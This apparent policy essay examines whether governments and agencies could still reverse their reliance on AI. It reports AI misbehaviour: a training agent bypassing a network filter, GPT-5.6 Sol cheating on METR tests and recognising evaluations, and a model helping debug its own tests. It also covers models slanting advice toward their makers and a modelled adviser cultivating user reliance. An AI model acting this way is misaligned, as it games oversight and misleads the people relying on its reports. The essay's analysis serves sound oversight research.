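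Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The four centres in Poland where they worked introduced an AI system that points out suspicious areas, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards.

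If the decline is real, doctors detected adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study also compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors or patients, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference. The review found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of loss.

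*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* adds that recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on how much the AI helps, although randomised trials had been promising. A hospital could therefore end up with less skilled doctors and little benefit from the AI. Withdrawing the AI would then be a better idea than it first appeared, but detection might be worse than before for a while.

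Neither Bastani nor Budzyń and their colleagues measured how long people take to recover after the AI is permanently removed, which is what the agency most needs to know. A researcher could find out by following the same endoscopists for a year after a hospital removed the system and recording whether and when they returned to 28.4 per cent.

### When governments and companies withdrew AI

Italy is a rare case where an outsider forced a company to withdraw an AI service. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy options and an age check.

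In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment, comparing more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who shared code on GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. But Italians also began using tools to get around internet blocks more often, so some of the programmers may have recovered because they had regained access to ChatGPT.

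*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later analysis by the same economists, covered more than 36,000 users and found different effects. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The safest conclusion is that programmers coped without ChatGPT. But it was only four months old, and no employer had spent years reorganising around it, so we can't infer from the ban how a country would cope now.

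OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. After the first withdrawal, in August 2025, protests led the company to promise within about a day to bring it back. In February 2026 it retired the model again, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That could still be many people, and some of them protested, but far fewer than in August. The August failure showed that OpenAI couldn't withdraw the model overnight without consequences it was unwilling to accept, not that it had permanently lost the ability to withdraw it. Users still had newer models both times, so neither withdrawal tested whether they could do without a chatbot.

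The American government tried to remove a supplier in 2026. Anthropic's terms didn't allow the military to use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department refused to accept those limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase them out. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model within days, according to a memo that Reuters saw.

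The same order thus took days to carry out in one department, while the president expected it to take six months in another. That figure was a political allowance, not a measurement, but it suggests that officials knew Claude would be harder to switch off where people had built it into their work. Court rulings also complicated the question of whose action could remove Claude. In March a federal judge in California suspended the order, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate Pentagon measure against Anthropic. Because agencies could turn to Anthropic's competitors, even a complete removal would have shown only that the government could do without Claude.

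Developers have also interrupted their own training. OpenAI's August 2026 pauses ended within weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models broke into real organisations during tests.

OpenAI's pause in September went further. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The pause had no fixed end date, and OpenAI itself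 decides when the condition has been met.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can survive stopping some of its most valuable work for a few weeks, but poor evidence that anyone else could make it stop. No court or regulator ordered them, and the companies chose what to pause and for how long. The Italian authority did impose its decision on an unwilling company, but that decision blocked a finished product in one country and had no effect on training anywhere.

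### How long does a pass last, and how far does it reach?

An agency that passes with 100 caseworkers in January and loses two a month will have 84 in September, the minimum it needs to pass, and 82 in October. If it tests itself only every January, it will spend the last three months of the year wrongly believing that it can still reverse the arrangement. The agency can work out how long a pass lasts by dividing its margin by the number of caseworkers it loses each month. Here the margin is 16, so the pass lasts eight months. A change in the form or the law could end it sooner.

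An agency that passes a drill on its own may still fail if other agencies withdraw their AI systems at the same time. The example assumes that 20 recruits are available each month. If two identical agencies with 100 caseworkers each have to share those recruits, each gets ten and ends up with a backlog of 27,500 instead of 15,000. Many organisations rely on models from the same few companies, so a serious fault in one model could force all its users to withdraw it in the same week.

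One country cannot safely assume that another's test result applies to it. Bergen compared the history of nuclear power in India, France and the United States and concluded that reversibility depends on context as well as the technology.

An agency that fails the test may still be able to recover. At 83 caseworkers it needs one more person, which is easy to fix if somebody has noticed. At 20 it needs 64 more to reach the line, which would take more than three months of hiring. Testing is most useful while the agency is still close to the line, but everything seems to be working then, so managers have the least reason to pay for a drill.

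### Could the agency go back, and should it?

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord used a similar name for a different procedure in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Their test detects status quo bias, a preference for the present state just because it is the present one. Suppose AI decides 60 per cent of an agency's claims, and an official thinks that reducing the share would make things worse. Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether increasing it would make things better. If she says no, she needs to explain why 60 per cent is the best share. If she can't, they would suspect her of bias.

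This test is about whether a change would be good, while the four questions are about whether anyone could carry it out. An agency may be able to return to caseworkers but have no good reason to, or it may have excellent reasons but be unable to because it has only 40 caseworkers.

The official's one reasonable defense is the cost of the transition. Bostrom and Ord accept that this can justify staying put, even if another state would be better once reached. But she needs to know how large the cost is. If her agency has 140 caseworkers, and a drill shows that they still decide 50 claims a month each, the backlog would peak at 6,000 claims, which would not be enough to justify staying put.

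## How can AI and its developers shape our sense of the time left?

How much time managers think they have affects whether they pay for a drill. The head of the welfare agency will put it off if she believes the agency could return to caseworkers at any point in the next ten years, and she won't bother if she believes the chance has already gone. Her sense of the time left therefore affects how long correction stays possible.

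AI systems and their developers can affect how much time people think is left to correct AI governance. A model's behaviour can spoil the measurements people use to track AI progress. Models also give advice, including advice about AI. Developers and forecasters publish estimates of how near some turning point is, and an estimate that enough people believe can change the outcome it describes. The evidence for these effects is uneven, so we call an effect demonstrated if researchers have observed it, plausible if its parts have support but nobody has observed the whole, and conjectural if it rests mainly on argument.

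### One model, three time horizons

Many forecasts of AI progress use METR's "time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the model can work. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours, though it may need only minutes.

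In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model broke task rules or exploited faults in the test more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. The result depended on how METR scored these cheating attempts.

The last column below shows how much this matters to someone waiting for a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. It assumes that the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to an April 2026 estimate by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads.

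| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Time until a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About 16 months |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 5 months |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range | Already passed |

The gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about a year and a half of progress at that rate. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI supplied. That is a sensible guess, but anyone who relies on the trend when data is missing will be slow to notice a model that departs from it.

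Nothing suggests that Sol was trying to influence forecasts. It made the measurement unreliable just by cheating on the tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes a similar finding from Anthropic in his review *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't mention this.

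Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse, became modestly more common, while most other results hardly changed. So recognising a test can affect the results, but Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that it hasn't distorted them much yet. He predicts that later models will recognise tests more often and mention it less.

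METR finds Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI detected and reported it. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. An outsider who sees fewer incidents can't tell whether the models have improved or the monitoring has stopped working. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle this, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

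### Models that help to run the tests

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the software used to test it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a model with bad goals could influence its own evaluation this way. It didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because its training methods were unlikely to produce coherent, dangerous goals and it had found no evidence of them.

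*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card, objects that this reasoning is circular. The objection holds against Anthropic's claim that it found no evidence, since Opus 4.6 had worked on the tests that might have produced that evidence. It holds less well against the argument from training methods, which doesn't depend on those tests, although that argument rests on judgement, not measurement. Nobody has shown that the model changed a result in its own favour. Anthropic's more ordinary worry is that hurried staff will accept code they don't fully understand.

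Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings behind its claim that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research by August 2026. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) give some reason for caution in *Value Leakage*. They asked coding agents to grade answers that were all written by one model but labelled as coming from different models. Every agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as a more capable model's. Anthropic's agent also preferred answers labelled as an old Claude model's to those labelled as an old OpenAI model's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of the two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

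Grading short answers is a different task from judging who led a piece of research, so this doesn't show that the 26 per cent is wrong. A constant bias couldn't by itself explain why the figure rose from under 1 per cent in six months, though a change in the rating model or in how staff record their work might. If the raters do favour Claude, they make full automation look nearer than it is.

The evidence shows that AI systems can make the usual measures of AI progress less reliable. It is plausible that this has already misled people about how much time they have, but nobody has traced a particular decision to a distorted measurement.

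### Do models give slanted advice about AI?

A minister who has never heard of METR may ask a chatbot whether AI will soon make her caseworkers obsolete. Betley and colleagues tested similar questions in two experiments. In one, a user considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. In the other, the user showed the model a post that criticised language models and tagged an AI company, then asked how likely it was that any company would reach artificial general intelligence with such models. The tagged company shouldn't affect the answer, but Claude's estimates again shifted in Anthropic's favour.

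OpenAI's models showed no such bias in these two experiments, and a Google model was slightly biased against Google. The researchers warn against ranking companies by these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude. Many of the biases were small, but the models' answers mostly didn't acknowledge them, and a user who asks a question only once can't notice them.

Finke and Casper (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Corporate Loyalty*. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their own makers' controversies more than other models did. The study found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. It doesn't show whether any company trained its models to do this, and the bias could be an accident of training.

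Models also seem to favour AI as a field. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) asked 11 models for advice on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what company to start. AI appeared in 75 per cent of their five-item lists, usually in first place. Since that may be good advice, the researchers also compared the models' salary estimates with official records. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11 per cent for AI jobs and 3.5 per cent for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to an AI one raised the predicted salary by about 10 per cent, although the real difference between such pairs was less than 3 per cent.

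These studies show models giving slanted answers. The slant plausibly affects how much time people think is left, but the direction of the effect isn't obvious. A model that exaggerates AI's prospects may make a minister hurry to regulate AI, or convince her that rebuilding a human workforce is pointless.

### How persuasive is AI, and for how long?

Slanted advice matters more if people act on it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In one experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI moved it 4.6 points more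 than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

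Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation is therefore unlikely to have a lasting effect on how much time a minister thinks is left to correct AI. Weekly conversations might, but these experiments didn't test that, and they didn't measure beliefs about the time left.

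### An adviser that benefits from reliance

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models what could happen over many conversations. An AI system that only gives advice seems safe because people can ignore it. In his model, though, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice can grow with use. If reliance doesn't fade between conversations, a message that encourages it has this effect:

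new reliance = old reliance + η × (1 − old reliance)

Reliance runs from 0 to 1, and η is the strength of the encouragement. The last term makes reliance grow more slowly as it approaches 1.

In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less useful message that encourages reliance. Its reward is the user's approval, and users who rely more on the adviser approve of it more. In Oberman's example, where η is 0.01, encouraging reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units but raises it by nearly 0.01 units in the next round, a gain that shrinks by 5 per cent in each later round.

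If the conversation lasts 15 rounds, encouraging reliance in the first round gains the adviser 0.097 units over the other 14, which is less than the adviser loses by sending the message, so the best policy is never to encourage reliance. If it lasts 16 rounds, the gain rises to 0.102 units, which is more than the loss, so the best policy includes encouraging reliance.

The extra round raises the user's reliance only to 1 per cent. The danger is in longer relationships, because if the conversations never ended, the same adviser would do best to encourage reliance for 64 rounds, until the user followed its advice about 47 per cent of the time. An adviser that gave more weight to future approval would encourage reliance further.

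A check at deployment can miss this completely. Inspectors who tried 15-round sessions would see only the most helpful answers. If they measured the user's reliance on the first day, they would correctly find none. Oberman proves that no limit on initial reliance can guarantee a small loss of control unless it also accounts for how long the relationship will last.

He compares two safeguards. An outside limit on how much the user relies on the adviser restricts how much more control the user can lose, and wiping the adviser's influence often enough removes its incentive to build more. Neither undoes what the user has already done on the adviser's recommendations. Both can also make good advice less useful, because it can benefit from a long memory and a trusting user.

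The mathematics holds only for a simplified person whose reliance is represented by a single number. The model leaves out people who learn from advice and then form their own plans. It also leaves out the decline of unused skills, which would make the problem worse. Oberman assumes that reliance increases approval and has no data on how fast reliance grows.

*Who's in Charge?* offers some support for the link with approval. Its researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

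The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average and became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The people who leave ratings may have changed over that year, so the researchers don't know what caused the increase. Oberman's model has a central assumption that reliance grows with use, but the researchers couldn't check this because they looked at each conversation separately.

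Oberman's mechanism is therefore plausible, but we can only guess how strong it is in real life. It could affect a minister's sense of how much time is left even if her AI adviser never mentioned time. Once she stopped checking the adviser's answers, she would be less likely to notice that her agency could no longer manage without it.

### Who says how much time is left?

Public estimates vary by decades, partly because they concern different things. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but might take considerably longer. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted in May 2023 that AI would overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". In late 2025, Kokotajlo estimated that general AI would arrive "around 2030", also with a lot of uncertainty.

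Larger groups of forecasters have given both earlier and later dates. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. The median expert gave 2050, assuming general AI arrives this century, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

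The business school IMD publishes an AI Safety Clock, on which midnight stands for the loss of control over AI. According to IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024), the clock started at 29 minutes to midnight. IMD moves it forward as AI becomes more capable, more independent and more closely linked to physical infrastructure, and moves it back in response to useful regulation.

| Issuer | Estimate | Possible interest |
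|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Perhaps 1 to 2 years from January 2026 | Runs a company that sells AI and seeks investors |
| Hinton | 5 to 20 years from May 2023 | Left Google to speak freely, and is now famous for his warnings |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures | Around 2030 | Leads a non-profit whose work matters more if AI is near |
| Metaculus | August 2028 or October 2032, depending on the definition | Forecasters want good scores, but must wait years for them |
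| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Needs a reputation for accuracy, and some panellists work in AI |
| IMD | 29 minutes to midnight in autumn 2024 | Sells executive courses on AI |

Only the IMD clock is meant to show how close people are to losing control, and nobody can convert its minutes into months. The other estimates are of when AI will reach some level of ability. The window for a particular correction could close years earlier, as in Kokotajlo's scenarios, or stay open long afterwards. Politicians can accurately quote whichever date suits them, such as 2028 to support acting now or 2050 to support waiting.

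These people's interests push them in different directions. A company may attract investors and staff by saying that powerful AI is near, and may gain from any strict rules that follow if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Another may avoid rules altogether by saying that the dangers are distant. Safety organisations raise money more easily when people are worried, while consultants can charge for either warnings or reassurance. We therefore can't tell whether a source's estimate is too early or too late just from knowing that it has an interest.

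### How did earlier deadlines fare?

Predictions about AI have failed in both directions. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later.

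In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. That hadn't happened across the industry by September 2025, but a year later even Narayanan thought it had happened at many companies. Amodei seems to have been too early by months rather than decades.

Cautious forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal performances in July 2025. A few well-known cases like these don't show which kind of mistake is more common.

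Deadlines for correction are harder to check. In 1989, Noel Brown of the United Nations Environment Programme told the Associated Press that governments had ten years to solve the greenhouse effect before it went beyond human control. He was predicting that by 1999 it would be too late to prevent a later catastrophe, which nobody could have confirmed or refuted when that year came. He also didn't specify which correction would become impossible, or for whom. The ten years passed without an obvious catastrophe, and people still quote him as an example of false alarm. A deadline this vague can damage the credibility of later warnings even if it was partly right.

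Confident public estimates are often wrong. Self-interest plausibly distorts them, but none of these cases shows that it caused the error. Simon and Hinton may simply have been too optimistic about their own field.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction can influence what it predicts. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a mathematical account of such predictions in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction "performatively stable" if it is still the best one after people have reacted to it. A situation can have one stable prediction or several.

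Suppose a parliament of 100 members is voting on a law that would make the welfare agency keep enough caseworkers to manage without AI. Twenty members will vote for it in any case and forty against. The other forty think it is a good law but don't want to anger the finance ministry for nothing, so they will support it only if they expect it to pass. If a trusted forecaster says it is too late for such a law, it gets 20 votes and fails. If she says it will pass, it gets 60 votes and passes. She would be right either way, so no one could tell from her record that her forecast had decided the vote.

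The effect is weaker if people respond gradually. Suppose the law's chance of passing is 20 per cent plus half of whatever chance the forecaster last announced. If she first announces 10 per cent, the true chance becomes 25 per cent. If she then announces 25 per cent, it rises to 32.5 per cent, and further updates bring it close to 40 per cent. Only a forecast of 40 per cent remains accurate after it is announced, so a pessimistic first forecast has little lasting effect if she has time to update it. But if parliament votes right after that first forecast, the law has only a 25 per cent chance of passing.

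The belief that it is too late can be self-fulfilling only where people's choices are the obstacle. Pessimism can stop a parliament from passing a law or persuade a state that inspections aren't worth negotiating. But neither pessimism nor optimism can change what records an agency has. Barnett's political pathways are therefore the most susceptible to this effect.

Reassurance can also lead people to wait until it is too late to act. The agency with 100 caseworkers was losing two a month and needed 84 to withdraw its AI system lawfully. If a report persuades its managers that they have five years, and they postpone the drill for one, they will have only 76 caseworkers when they run it, eight too few.

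Some evidence suggests that political forecasts affect behaviour. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, found that people became more certain of an election result when they saw a candidate's probability of winning than when they saw the expected share of the vote. In a game where voting cost money, lopsided probabilities made people less likely to vote.

In AI governance, the clearest candidate for a self-fulfilling forecast is the belief that rivals won't stop. Anthropic gave its competitors' behaviour as one reason for dropping its commitment to pause. If every leading company expects the others to continue, they may all continue, and each will seem to have predicted correctly. But they might continue for the money regardless of what they expect of each other. Forecasts have been shown to change outcomes in general, but it is conjecture that they have already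 closed any part of the window for correcting AI governance.

### Checks that don't depend on AI companies or their models

The welfare agency can count its caseworkers, run a drill and compare the results with its original baseline without help from an AI system or its supplier. These figures show how much longer the agency can still go back, though not when AI will surpass people.

Checking the models themselves without AI is harder, even for their critics. Finke and Casper used a Google model to help select their news stories, and Betley and colleagues used a Claude model to judge whether other models had disclosed their bias. In *Who's in Charge?*, Claude models also rated the conversations. The researchers compared a sample of these ratings with human ones, and more than 95 per cent were within one level, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. An expert checked 200 of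 the job titles that a model had sorted for Trabelsi and colleagues, and agreed with 190.

Outside engineers could check Anthropic's 26 per cent figure in a similar way. If they rated a random sample of 200 research tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, they could estimate the true share to within about 6 percentage points. A user can also run a simple version of Betley's experiment by asking the same question in two separate conversations and changing only the company's name.

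Evaluators need independence as well as good methods. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on Sol before METR could publish it. METR says this approval step was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. In his review of Opus 4.6, Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, who called for outside evaluators "with real authority" after reading that the model had helped debug its own tests.

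A source with a stake in the answer can still be right, and AI companies often know things that nobody else does. A minister can discount a company's claim without ignoring it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the window for some correction will close within five years, and a company that benefits from urgency warns her that it will. If the company would give that warning 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 60 per cent of the time when it was false, she should raise her estimate to 60 per cent. If an independent evaluator would give the same warning 80 per cent of the time when it was true and 20 per cent of the time when it was false, hearing it from the evaluator instead should raise her estimate from 50 to 80 per cent.

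Anthropic's claims deserve more weight when they are inconvenient for the company. It had little to gain, except a reputation for candour, by revealing that Opus 4.6 had worked on its own tests, so that disclosure is stronger evidence than the company's assurance that this work did no harm.

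## What should be done when the threshold cannot be seen?

A minister can discount a company's warnings and run every drill without knowing how many more decisions her agency can hand to AI before nobody could take them back. She still has to decide whether to hand over more. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man with a similar problem. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he can try every setting, but after the trial he must either return to his old setting or move up by one, and he can never choose a lower one. Each move up earns him $10,000.

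Every week he has an excellent reason to move up a setting, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. But settings that are far apart do feel different, and by setting 1,000 he is in such pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to get back to 0.

### Why each step looks harmless

The man prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences run in a circle (philosophers call them intransitive), so he can't rank the settings from best to worst. If each week he only compares his present setting with the next one, he will always prefer the next one and never find a reason to stop.

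The welfare agency is in a similar position if it lets caseworkers go one at a time, since each departure saves a salary. Unless something like the legal cap on the backlog sets a minimum number of caseworkers, the argument for letting one more go is as good when 60 remain as it was when there were 160.

One possible reply is that the steps only seem harmless. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy's proposal that the man describe each setting many times. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent. He would then know that moving up slightly increases his expected pain, and he could stop where the added pain outweighed the money. This is sensible advice when someone can measure the effect of a step, and it is a good argument for drills.

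Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think that treating each step as a small risk removes the puzzle. Suppose each cigarette has the same small chance of starting a cancer. The case for smoking the fiftieth is then as good as the case for smoking the first, so a smoker who weighs each one separately should either smoke them all or never start. Yet it seems reasonable to smoke a few and then quit. The window for correcting AI could close in the same way. If each new use of AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying something that a correction needed, a hundred uses would have a 39 per cent chance of doing so. A government that accepted the first risk would have the same reason to accept the hundredth, so it has to decide how much risk it will accept in total.

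They also describe a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets the earlier steps and has no reason to expect more. He ends up in the same agony, but it is hard to say he chose irrationally. The ordinary self-torturer has no such excuse, because he can see the whole series of steps. Governments often resemble the man with amnesia. Ministers and managers change jobs every few years, and each newcomer sees only one small step from where the last one stopped.

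### Fix a stopping point, or just stop in time?

Quinn's own remedy was for the man to plan a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it unless he learns something he hadn't anticipated. Planning to stop at 300 gives him a reason to stop there that he didn't have at 299. The philosopher Michael Bratman adds that the man should expect to regret abandoning the plan, because he would probably then continue all the way to 1,000.

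Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt this. Someone who plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26 has $10,000 more and feels no worse, so it is unclear what mistake she made. A rational person who passes 25 can still stop well before the pain becomes unbearable. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, has a different objection. A man who goes all the way to 1,000 without ever making a plan has clearly gone wrong, but a theory about keeping to plans doesn't explain how, because he had no plan to break.

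Tenenbaum and Raffman's explanation is that the self-torturer has a vague project, a life reasonably free of pain. Writing a good book is another vague project. The writer has to work on many days, but no particular afternoon is essential. She can therefore fail through a long series of choices, none of which was irrational by itself. The project requires her to write often enough, and it permits her to write on a given afternoon even if she would rather read the newspaper and one afternoon won't matter. Similarly, the self-torturer may refuse the money at any reasonable setting, and he must refuse it at some setting before it is too late.

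White prefers to judge the man by the plans he could reasonably have adopted, whether or not he adopted one. This seems the better standard for public officials. A minister whose agency has lost the ability to work without AI can't defend herself by saying that nobody wrote down a minimum.

The account of vague projects is persuasive as a theory of rational choice, but "stop in time" is rather weak advice for a government. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that people who take a break from an urgent memo to surf the web usually do stop with enough time left, without any special technique. But the person who takes that break will also suffer if the memo is late, whereas the agency manager who makes the saving may have left before anybody needs the caseworkers. White concedes that plans are reasonable practical advice even if they don't solve the philosophical puzzle. A written minimum at least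 lets other people see that the agency has fallen below it.

The exact figure will be somewhat arbitrary. In the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), the philosopher Luke Elson says he would accept an occasional ache from a similar device in return for £50,000, though £40,000 or £60,000 would also be reasonable. He thinks the 2°C limit on global warming is similarly arbitrary, but that governments should keep to it anyway.

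### Does it take a rival?

Chrisoula Andreou's work on the environment suggests that competition can't fully explain reckless AI development. In the usual explanation, each company or country would like to slow down but fears that the others won't. *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005) argues that even a completely united group can ruin its surroundings if the damage comes in negligible amounts. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Dynamic Choice* (2007), gives the example of a community that values its health but also enjoys luxuries whose production causes cancer. One more month of luxury makes no noticeable difference to anyone's health, so every month the community has a reason to continue.

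If she is right, a treaty that ended the race between the United States and China would not by itself keep the window open. Each country could still give up its ability to work without AI, one convenient step at a time. Rivalry also gives states a reason to continue even after they notice they are losing this ability.

Elson adds that government policies can also be negligible steps. A small rise in British aviation tax may cost jobs at a regional airport and make almost no difference to the climate. A single country's AI rule could look just as pointless if opponents judged it in isolation.

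### What is it worth to keep an option?

A plan needs some estimate of the value of being able to stop. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis underestimates this value when one choice is irreversible and better information is on the way. They studied decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. A government that preserves the area can still develop it later, but a government that develops it can't restore it. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future with its average therefore favours development too often, because the calculation leaves out the chance to learn and change course. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping that chance, and Arrow and Fisher called their version "quasi-option value".

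Suppose it costs 5 to preserve the means of restraining AI, such as trained inspectors and a register of chips. Without that spending, the means will disappear with probability 0.3. Restraint will prove necessary with probability 0.1, and if it is necessary but impossible, the loss is 1,000. These numbers are invented, and the two events are independent. The expected loss from doing nothing is

0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 30

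so spending 5 saves 30.

But the early measure may itself be hard to undo. A licensing system, for example, can create an agency and a group of licensed companies that both want to keep it. Suppose that this costs another 40 if restraint turns out to be unnecessary, which happens with probability 0.9. The total expected cost of acting is then

5 + 0.9 × 40 = 41

and it is better to do nothing. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, summarises a more general form of the argument by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Anyone who makes an irreversible commitment that could have waited gives up an option, so the commitment needs a larger expected benefit to justify it. That applies to passing a law that nobody can repeal as well as to building a model that nobody can recall.

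The answer depends heavily on how likely restraint is to be necessary. With the other numbers unchanged, the measure that is easy to undo is worthwhile if that probability is above 1.7 per cent, and the one that is hard to undo is worthwhile if it is above 13 per cent. Two people who put the probability at 2 and 10 per cent should therefore both support the first measure and reject the second, even though they disagree a great deal about AI.

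Governments can also wait for better evidence. Suppose that the 30 per cent risk of losing the means of restraint is spread evenly over three years, and that after one year everyone will know whether restraint is necessary. A government that waits has an 11 per cent chance of losing the means during that year. Including the burden of preserving them later if necessary, waiting has an expected loss of about 12. That is better than adopting the hard-to-undo measure now (41) or never acting (30), but worse than adopting the easily undone one (5). If the evidence takes two years, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 22. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if people will learn whether restraint is necessary before the means are gone, and recognition lags make that doubtful.

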